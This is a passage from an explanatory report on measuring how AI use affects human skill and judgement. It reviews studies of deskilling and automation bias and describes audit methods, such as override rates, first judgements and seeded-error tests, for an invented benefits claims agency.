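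The formula also treats every examination as independent, but some doctors may lose far more skill than others. Suppose 20 doctors perform the 810 examinations in each period, and the true change varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The power to detect an average fall of 6 points then drops from 80% to about 70%. Extra examinations by the same 20 doctors would do little to reduce the uncertainty this variation causes, so recruiting more doctors would help more.

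The claims agency could run a test of this size. To detect a rise in wrong decisions from 22% to 28%, it would need the same 810 or so claims in each period. Forty competent caseworkers, deciding 10 claims a week each, would finish each period's claims in about two weeks.

### Telling lost skill from other causes

A low score on the first day without AI may have several causes, some much easier to fix than others. Retesting after a short period of practice shows whether people have lost the skill or are only out of practice. Suppose a group of caseworkers averages 5 claims in the first week without AI and 9 in the third. They had kept most of their skill, and the agency mainly has to plan for two weeks of low output. If they still average 5 in the third week, they probably need training.

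People also improve on a second test because they know what to expect. The auditor should use fresh claims each time and, if possible, retest some caseworkers who had no practice in between as a comparison. She should report newcomers separately, because those who improve may be learning the work for the first time. Someone who once knew how to weigh medical evidence will usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it, so the speed of improvement helps distinguish deskilling from never-skilling.

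A separate comparison can test whether people do worse because they aren't trying. The auditor can choose half of the caseworkers by lot and give them a reason to try harder, such as a bonus for correct decisions or a warning that a senior colleague will review every case. If they do much better than the rest, low effort accounts for at least part of the shortfall. She can also record how long people spend on each file and which documents they open. In a study of colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when they used AI to look for polyps. Measuring doctors' eye movements with the AI off, before and after months of use, would show whether they still search the whole picture.

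Low effort still counts as a loss if it would persist in an emergency. But people who stop looking carefully because they expect the AI to return tomorrow may behave differently when they know it will be gone for a month. They may need clear instructions and supervision rather than retraining.

The auditor tests each part of the job separately to find skills that have moved to new tasks. For a caseworker, the parts might be finding the relevant evidence in a file, applying the rules to agreed facts, weighing conflicting medical reports, and explaining a decision. She might have become slower at finding evidence but better at explaining decisions, because she has edited thousands of drafts. Her total score could stay the same even though she could do little in an outage unless someone else found the evidence for her.

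The Japanese study shows how an overall rate can hide such differences. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors had found more of the larger and more dangerous growths without the AI than with it. They suggested that the AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 invasive cancers without the AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They argued that these growths, about 2 cm across on average, would be hard to overlook, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the study hadn't measured. This dispute is about performance with AI rather than skill without it, but an auditor who recorded only whether doctors found any adenoma would have missed the difference between the groups.

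### Why questionnaires can't replace a test

Asking people whether AI has made them worse is far easier than testing them. GI & Hepatology News reports that a quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed in the Veterans study worried about relying too much on the AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance. The surveys covered different people and tools, so the gap isn't surprising, but neither survey measured how many doctors had lost skills.

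People who always work with AI have little evidence about what they could do without it. A caseworker whose drafts are nearly always right may credit herself with the AI's accuracy. A conscientious colleague may fear that she has forgotten everything and then decide 10 claims a week by hand. Staff may also give the answer they think will protect their jobs or their access to the tool.

A validated questionnaire about dependence on AI doesn't necessarily show how well people work without it. The LLM-D12 has 12 items about dependence on large language models. Half cover relying on a model for decisions and mental work, and half cover treating it as a companion. Its validation, with more than 500 people in Britain, mainly showed that answers to related items agree and that the two halves measure different things. This doesn't mean that people with high scores perform worse without the model.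 Someone could feel uneasy without a chatbot and still do excellent work, while a newcomer who feels no attachment to AI might never have learned to assess evidence.

Questionnaires are still useful for deciding whom to test and for finding out how people feel about working without AI, which may affect how hard they try. The agency could give such a questionnaire to the caseworkers in its next skill test and check whether the scores predict unaided performance.

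## What studies show about skill loss under AI use

Studies of how AI use affects skill have had mixed results. In some, people who had used AI did worse without it than people who had never had it, while in others they did better. The results differ partly because some researchers studied people learning a new skill, while others studied experienced people who might lose an old one. The invented claims agency employs both newcomers and veterans, so its auditor needs evidence about both.

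### Learning a new skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

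The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Lenharo. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, so its exact size is slightly unclear. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about one trial in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. These questions also best match the job of checking an AI's work.

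The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. But they all finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
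| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

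The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, much like the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This gap is weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning, because the groups are tiny and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Developers who were curious about Trio would probably have asked more questions and scored higher whatever assistant they had.

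The developers had to learn something new, and those who used AI scored lower at every level of programming experience. More than half of the developers had been coding for at least seven years.

The trial also shows how hard it is to keep AI out of a test of unaided skill. In an early pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

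Larger trials have taken place in schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three groups among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. One group used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, another used a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, and the third had only their textbooks and notes. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

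Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on practice problems, then 17% worse on an exam without the chatbot. Students with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about as well as the textbook group on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots taught very well. This trial is stronger evidence than the table above that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided who got which chatbot.

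The harm can last for weeks. Fan's 2026 review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted chatbot use or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

Fan also cites records of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could answer. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised tests. Other things also changed in those years, so the records can't prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

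### Effort and persistence

People may also do worse without AI because they give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-5-based assistant that already had each answer. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

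The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who hadn't solved 74% and skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap may be an artefact of how they excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, because such people probably couldn't do fractions at all. But people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group.

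In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before any AI appeared. The gap shrank but was still statistically significant, with people who had used AI answering 71% correctly and the others 77%. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not significant. In a third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, people who had used AI answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

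| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, flawed exclusions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a prior test | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The people with AI had either practised less or tried less hard, and the experiments can't fully separate the two. Pay may have mattered as well. Participants received the same amount however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist once the AI was taken away. A caseworker who knows that a family's rent depends on her decision may behave differently.

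Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used it. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. The 37 people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%. They had worked without help, like the group that never had AI, so their higher score must come from chance or from the sort of person who ignores an assistant. The same could explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers, so the result may not show that hints help.

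### Losing an old skill

The best evidence on what happens when people lose a tool they have used for many years comes from automation that predates language models. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For about a decade, its accountants had used specialised software to calculate how much value its equipment and other long-term assets lost each year. Finnish law makes this difficult because the figures for a company's accounts and its taxes can differ, and the mismatch builds up over time. The software produced both sets of figures and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left people to do most of this work in spreadsheets.

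One accountant found that she had been deskilled and no longer remembered how to do the work. A colleague was "never-skilled": she had never known how, because she had only ever done the work with the software. Neither had noticed while the software was running. It had been so reliable that they saw little point in reading its help pages or training on new tax rules.

They couldn't even tell the company what the new system needed to do. The system left out an allocation that the old software had made automatically, which somebody had dismissed as a luxury. Nobody made the allocation for two years, and the accountants discovered the problem when the balance sheet didn't match. If the claims agency asked its caseworkers to list everything the AI does for them, the list would probably have similar gaps.

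The accountants recovered. They studied the regulations, copied the old software's forms into Excel, checked their results against the software's past calculations, wrote manuals for each other and took courses. They also paid the software's maker for advice on the hardest cases. One accountant now spent most of her time on a task that had been a sideline. Their recovery depended on an outside firm that still understood the work, and an agency might find no such firm if every other agency had been using the same AI.

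Lenharo's article makes the evidence sound broader than it is by describing a group of accountants who had forgotten several routine tasks. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only three had used both systems, and one of those was the manager. Nobody tested the accountants before or after. The study is a convincing account of how a loss can stay hidden, but it doesn't show how common or how large such losses are.

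Pilots have used automation for longer, and researchers can test them in simulators. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

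The study tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier test of the same people, so it can't show exactly how much skill anyone had lost. But it suggests that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about manual control in 1983 and right to worry about knowledge of what the machine is doing. Claims work involves almost nothing like manual flying. A caseworker who must remember three medical reports and notice that one contradicts the others uses the kind of skill the pilots had trouble with. Office skills may therefore fade more than the pilots' results on manual control suggest, though nobody appears to have compared them directly.

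### Evidence that AI can build skill

The largest trial of AI and learning found a benefit. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, forecasting and machine learning. They helped instructors design their own AI tools instead of giving every class the same chatbot. Some instructors built tutors that set practice questions, some built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had students interview simulated managers and customers. A lottery decided which classes got their tools at once and which waited a term.

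Students then took exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. Li and colleagues compared how much scores in the two sets of classes had changed from earlier years. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student past about 13% of her classmates. The estimate was 0.26 when each class counted equally.

This is good evidence that AI can help people learn things they can later do alone, but weaker evidence that the AI itself caused the improvement. An instructor who spends weeks building a tutor may also think harder about what students find difficult, and the trial had no group of instructors who put the same effort into better worksheets. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compared teacher-designed AI with whatever students were already doing.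 It was also too small to show which tools worked.

Even an ordinary AI assistant sometimes helps people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a supervised experiment with 211 participants. Access to AI during a study session raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and a smaller gain remained after a week. People with AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, which may have inflated the initial gain. As in the Trio trial, the benefit went mainly to people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

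Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to diagnose in an email to their boss. Those who used AI wrote much better emails. When they later answered questions about the problem without AI, they did no worse than the others, and the less educated participants did slightly better. Because the questions covered the same problem, they tested what people remembered and understood rather than whether they could solve a new one. Cruces and colleagues paid people according to their performance, including in the unaided part, which may help explain why they didn't find the harm that Liu and colleagues did.

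In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it, although most members of the public surveyed had predicted that such practice would make people worse at writing alone. Those who practised with the AI also did better than people who looked up examples on Google or got feedback from human editors. Just seeing a letter that the AI had improved worked about as well as practising with it. Cover letters follow a fairly standard pattern, which one good example can teach. It is much less clear whether one example can teach someone to weigh medical evidence.

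In another trial that Fan describes, 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them but did none of the task for them. They improved by about one standard deviation, a very large effect.

In a workplace study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve about 15% more issues an hour. According to ZNetwork's *The Other Thing Work Produces*, agents who had used the assistant kept part of their improvement when it was temporarily unavailable. They may have learned good answers by reading its suggestions. An auditor can look for the same effect in an organisation's own records by comparing experienced AI users' output during past outages with their output before they started using AI.

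AI now plays Go far better than any professional. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and those moves got better. These results show no sign of skill loss among professionals, but the study had no comparison group without access to AI, so the improvement may have other causes. Some players may also simply have memorised openings that the programs often play.

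Go players study with AI but have to play tournaments without it, and they soon learn whether they won. Caseworkers, by contrast, use AI in the work itself and may never learn that a decision was wrong.

### What the evidence lacks

Most of these experiments are very short. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, and Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes. Even Barcaui's 45 days is short compared with the accountants' ten years. Some harms may grow with time and others may vanish after a few days of practice, so we can't calculate the loss over a career from the loss in a 15-minute session. A few researchers have used longer records of ordinary practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift between groups of competitive programmers towards a style of practice consistent with AI help, but it does not show that AI caused the shift.

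Few studies test experts at the work they know best. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and the experienced developers in the Trio trial were learning something unfamiliar. The colonoscopy research is the main exception, and its results conflict. The studies of accountants and pilots may be more relevant to the claims agency's veterans than any of the chatbot trials, although neither group used modern AI.

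The AI in the trials is also out of date. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin GPT-4o, and Cruces and colleagues GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues used the more recent GPT-5, but mainly to supply answers it already had to fraction problems. In all of these studies, people typed questions into a chat window, whereas many workers now hand whole tasks to an AI and look only at the result. Shen and Tamkin expect this to do more damage to learning, because even composing a question makes people think about the task. But a better model might also be a better teacher, and we can't tell from these trials which effect is larger.

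Few of these studies have been independently replicated. Liu and colleagues repeated their own experiment and found a much smaller effect after they fixed the exclusions, which is a good reason for other teams to repeat the other studies. The published results may also overstate the effects on average. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power. Fan also cites an analysis of mathematics teaching that found substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones.

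AI companies' records of conversations are far larger than any of these trials, but they don't include later tests of the users. For example, Anthropic sorted 574,740 student conversations and classed about 47% as direct requests with little further engagement. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction, and proposes linking consenting users' conversations to later tests of what they can do without AI.

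### What seems to decide the outcome

How AI use affects people's skills most plausibly depends on whether they still do the part of the task they need to learn. That would explain why the plain chatbot in Turkey did damage, the version that gave hints did no detectable damage, and people gained a lot when the AI only commented on their own attempts. But Fan points out that researchers have randomised which kind of AI people get, never how they use it. The kind of AI doesn't determine how people use it, since a student can click through hints without thinking or study a complete answer line by line.

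Making people work harder doesn't always help either. In a term-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also describes, some students got specific directions for improving their work and others got only prompts to reflect on it. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with the directions. The cover-letter result also suggests that people can learn something from a good example without struggling first. Beginners may need to see good work first and then produce some themselves.

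Cruces and colleagues found that people who used AI heavily tended to write good emails whether or not they put in much effort. But their later answers without AI were substantially better only if they had combined heavy use with sustained effort. Since people chose how hard to work, the difference could partly reflect the kind of people they were. Still, the finding suggests that managers should worry about a caseworker who signs AI drafts quickly, even when the drafts are good.

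Skill also seems to last better when people regularly have to perform without AI and find out how well they did. Go professionals do this at every tournament, while the accountants went years without having to. This comparison is the weakest of all, because the two groups differ in talent, motivation and much else.

The claims agency has arranged its work badly by these standards. Its caseworkers see the AI's draft before forming their own view, seldom open the file, and get little feedback unless a claimant appeals. Newcomers are most at risk because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. The agency could have caseworkers record their own decision and reasons before the draft appears, then compare the two. This would take time, and on the available evidence it might not work.

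An agency could test this with its own trial. Half of the newcomers, chosen at random, would decide each claim before seeing the draft, while the others worked as they do now. After a year, both groups would decide claims unaided for a week. If unaided output has a standard deviation of 4 claims a week, the trial would need about 63 people in each group to detect a difference of 2 claims with 80% power (2 × 7.84 × 4² ÷ 2²). An agency with 400 caseworkers is unlikely to hire 126 newcomers in a year, so it would need to run the trial with other agencies or keep adding recruits for several years.

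## Auditing judgement when a human still signs the decision

Caseworkers who can decide claims by hand may still sign whatever the AI drafts. At the invented claims agency, a caseworker has a draft on her screen, a button to approve it and 25 claims to finish by Friday. If she approves the draft without weighing the evidence, the agency's records will contain her name, the date and a reasoned decision, just as they would if she had spent an hour on it. An outage won't expose the problem either, because without a draft she has to weigh the evidence herself. A doctor can likewise accept a suggested diagnosis, or a judge sign a drafted ruling, without weighing the evidence.

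The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers who use software to score job applicants and reported on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, says most of the employers believed the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice the scores often determined the outcome. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate, but he concentrated on those marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though he clicked the button each time. Its test is whether somebody with the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision really considers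 it.

That manager exercised judgement over the applicants he liked and almost none over the rest. An auditor at the claims agency should therefore examine refusals and approvals separately.

### Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the AI didn't flag it, and an error of commission if she adopts a wrong recommendation.

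*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines the related term over-reliance as relying on a model beyond what its abilities warrant, and stresses that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A caseworker may distrust the AI and still over-rely on it because she has no time to do anything else, so a questionnaire about trust won't measure over-reliance.

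A recent experiment shows that over-reliance can coexist with better results. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from the textbooks and guidelines it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

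In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6%). When they thought that none of the passages supported the AI's answer, they kept their own 23 times out of 25. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own only 8 times out of 23 (34.8%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 53%).

These numbers are small, and the passages may not have caused the difference. A physician who was starting to doubt her answer might have been more inclined to see support for the AI's answer. The physicians were also answering written questions, with no patient to examine. But a hospital that measured only accuracy would have seen a large improvement and no sign that its doctors were giving up correct answers.

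In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice two weeks later. In about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for bad advice. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. The 7% isn't comparable with the figures above, which cover only the occasions when the physician was right and the AI wrong. Of all 736 decisions, those physicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 17, or 2.3%.

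The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own jobs, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably trying to finish quickly. The agency can't take a rate of automation bias from these studies and has to test its own staff on its own claims.

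### Override rates

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of drafts that caseworkers change. The agency's software probably records it already, but the auditor should count changes to the outcome separately from spelling corrections.

In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition is essential because a perfect reviewer will agree with 96% of an AI's drafts if 96% of them are right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that counting agreement doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who reached the same answer themselves.

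The same override rate can come from very different workforces. In each row below, caseworkers correct 180 of the week's 10,000 drafts, an override rate of 1.8%.

| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts that caseworkers catch | Wrong drafts they sign each week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 20 |
| 4% | 45% | 220 |
| 18% | 10% | 1,620 |

The override rate also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a caseworker can approve a draft with one click but has to write a page to change it, she will approve some drafts to avoid the writing. She may approve others because she fears being penalised for overriding the AI. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers need to be confident this won't happen.

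Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If overrides fall by half in a month when neither the AI nor the mix of claims has changed, the auditor should find out why.

### Time spent on each case

The agency can also log how long a caseworker has each draft open and which documents she looks at. With the AI, she has an average of 1.6 hours for a claim, including phone calls and letters. If she signs a refusal three minutes after opening the draft and never opens the 60-page file, she hasn't weighed the evidence in the file.

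A long review time proves much less. She may have left the draft open while she was away, or read every page looking for reasons to agree. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had to rate every cited passage before continuing, so a log of what they opened would have looked thorough even in the 15 cases where they gave up a right answer because the AI's wrong one seemed well supported. Experienced people also work faster, so a veteran who goes straight to the one letter that matters could look careless beside a newcomer who reads everything.

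Once caseworkers know that managers are timing them, they can leave drafts open while they do something else. The auditor will learn most from logs that the agency collected before anyone thought of using them to time reviews. She can use the fastest approvals to decide where to look more closely.

### A first judgement before the draft

The agency can find out whether a caseworker has a view of her own by asking for it before she sees the AI's. It gives her the file without the AI's draft or evidence summary, and has her record an outcome, the evidence that decided it and her reasons. Then she sees the draft and makes her final decision. Experienced colleagues who have seen neither answer decide the claim separately, so that the auditor knows which answer was right.

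She can then calculate two rates, as the dermatology researchers did. The first is how often caseworkers switch to the AI's answer when theirs was wrong and the AI's was right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. A good reviewer scores highly on both. A reviewer who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

If the decision is an amount, the auditor can also measure how far the caseworker moved towards the AI:

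Weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) ÷ (AI's amount − first amount)

A caseworker who first thinks a claimant should get £80 a week, sees £120 in the AI's draft and signs for £110 has moved £30 of the £40 towards the AI's figure, which gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.75. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk. A high weight is harmful only if the AI is wrong. The weight can't be calculated if the caseworker's first amount equals the AI's.

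The main drawback of asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation is that it changes the behaviour being audited. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, so caseworkers will probably do better during the test than in an ordinary week. This makes the method less reliable as an audit, though attractive as a permanent working practice.

It is also slow. A claim takes 4 hours by hand instead of 1.6, so if every caseworker did one claim a week this way, the agency would decide 600 fewer claims each week. It would get 400 first judgements, but if 4% of drafts are wrong, only about 16 of those judgements would concern a wrong draft. In the rest, there would be no AI mistake for the caseworker to resist.

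### Seeded errors

A seeded-error test avoids this waste because every draft the auditor plants among the real ones is wrong. She should copy mistakes the AI has actually made. Appeals will supply some, but claimants rarely appeal when the agency wrongly pays them, so she also needs mistakes that experienced caseworkers find when they decide a random sample of signed claims again. A reviewer must be able to find each mistake from the file, since otherwise missing it isn't evidence of poor judgement.

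Suppose the agency plants 50 errors among each week's 10,000 drafts for four weeks, and caseworkers catch 90 of the 200. The catch rate is 45%. Its standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 52%.

The agency now knows roughly which row of the table describes it. If 4% of real drafts are wrong and caseworkers catch them at the same 45% rate, correct overrides make up 0.04 × 0.45, or 1.8%, of all cases. The agency could not have judged vigilance from this low rate alone, because caseworkers who caught nine out of ten mistakes would have produced the same figure if 2% of drafts were wrong. A high override rate can also mislead. If the caseworkers also changed 3% of the correct drafts, the total override rate would be about 4.7%, which is higher than the share of drafts that are wrong, yet they would still miss over half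 of the mistakes. The auditor should therefore have somebody check a sample of the changes too.

It also helps to sort the planted errors by what a reviewer has to do to find them. Suppose 100 of the errors were contradictions within the draft, and caseworkers caught 75 of them. The other 100 were documents missing from the evidence summary, and they caught 15. These caseworkers read drafts quite carefully but seldom open the file, and more training in the rules wouldn't help much with that.

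The results describe the agency rather than individual caseworkers. If each planted error goes to a different caseworker, half of the 400 caseworkers receive one and the rest receive none, and anyone can miss a single error. Measuring one caseworker's catch rate to within 20 percentage points would take about 24 planted errors.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online essay, suggests the same kind of test to check whether people are rubber-stamping an AI's decisions. A reader objected that the test would concentrate on failures that are easy to anticipate and ignore institutional reasons for bad oversight, such as fear of liability or slow responses to problems that reviewers correctly report. The auditor can address part of this objection by tracking whether anyone acts on the planted mistakes that reviewers report, but she can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody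 has thought of.

### Protecting claimants during the test

The safest claim to plant is a copy of a closed one under an invented name, because nobody is waiting for the decision. The software should mark it so that signing it can't send a letter, start or stop a payment, or change a real person's record. The test mainly takes up staff time. At 1.6 hours each, 200 planted claims would occupy eight caseworkers for a week.

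Altering the draft of a live claim is more realistic and more dangerous. If the agency does this, a second caseworker should decide the claim from the unaltered draft at the same time, so that the claimant gets a proper decision and waits no longer than usual. The agency should leave out urgent claims, such as those from people without food or about to lose their homes.

In both versions, somebody outside the caseworkers' line of management keeps the list of plants and checks every evening that the software has intercepted all the signed ones. If one gets through, the agency stops the test until it has corrected the decision and found the fault. After the test, the agency deletes the altered drafts so that neither a caseworker nor the AI later treats one as a precedent.

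Staff should know that the agency plants errors from time to time, but not when. If the tests are secret, staff may feel that their managers are trying to trap them, and may start rejecting correct drafts to be safe.

### When staff learn to spot the plants

Caseworkers can recognise a copied claim if its reference number is out of sequence, its medical letter comes from a clinic that closed two years ago, or nobody answers the claimant's phone. They will also notice if the planted errors are always missing documents or always arrive on a Tuesday, and they will tell each other. They may then catch nearly every planted error but as few real mistakes as before, leading the auditor to report wrongly that vigilance has improved.

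She can make the plants harder to recognise by using recent files, updating the dates, varying the errors and keeping plants rare. She can also ask caseworkers afterwards to pick out the plants from a mixed list of recent claims. If they do much better than chance, the catch rate probably overstates how often they catch errors in real claims.

A more direct check is to have experienced caseworkers decide 500 ordinary signed claims again by hand. If caseworkers catch 45% of wrong drafts and 4% of drafts are wrong, about 2.2% of all claims go out with a missed mistake, or 11 in the sample. If the catch rate on planted errors later rises to 80% and the improvement is real, a new sample should contain about 4. If it still contains 11, the staff have probably learned to recognise planted errors. Each sample would occupy 50 caseworkers for a week, so the agency might do this only once a year.

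### Whether oversight needs practice

A low catch rate may mean that caseworkers aren't trying, or that they can no longer tell a good decision from a bad one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that the second problem will grow. Much as Bainbridge did for plant operators, it reasons that people stay competent to oversee an AI only by doing the work that the AI now does. A better AI leaves them with less practice, so they become worse at noticing its remaining mistakes. The article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots have to do.

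The Trio trial gives this argument some support, because the developers who had worked without AI had their biggest advantage on questions about finding errors. A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, also suggests that experience helps people resist bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, the least experienced rated 79.7% of the images correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Because the two groups did almost equally well with good advice, a hospital with a reliable AI might not notice that it was losing the people best able to resist a mistake. But the study didn't test whether senior radiologists become worse at checking when they stop reading images unaided.

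One reply is that checking is a separate skill that an organisation can train directly. A proofreader can find mistakes in a novel she couldn't have written, and a caseworker can check the total of a claimant's payslips without ever having decided a claim. The reply is convincing where checking is much easier than doing the task, but weaker where the two are nearly the same. To check how a draft weighs two conflicting medical reports, for example, a caseworker has to read both and weigh them herself.

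There is little direct evidence about training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half received recommendations with no planted errors. The first group scored 73.3% on average and the second 84.9%.

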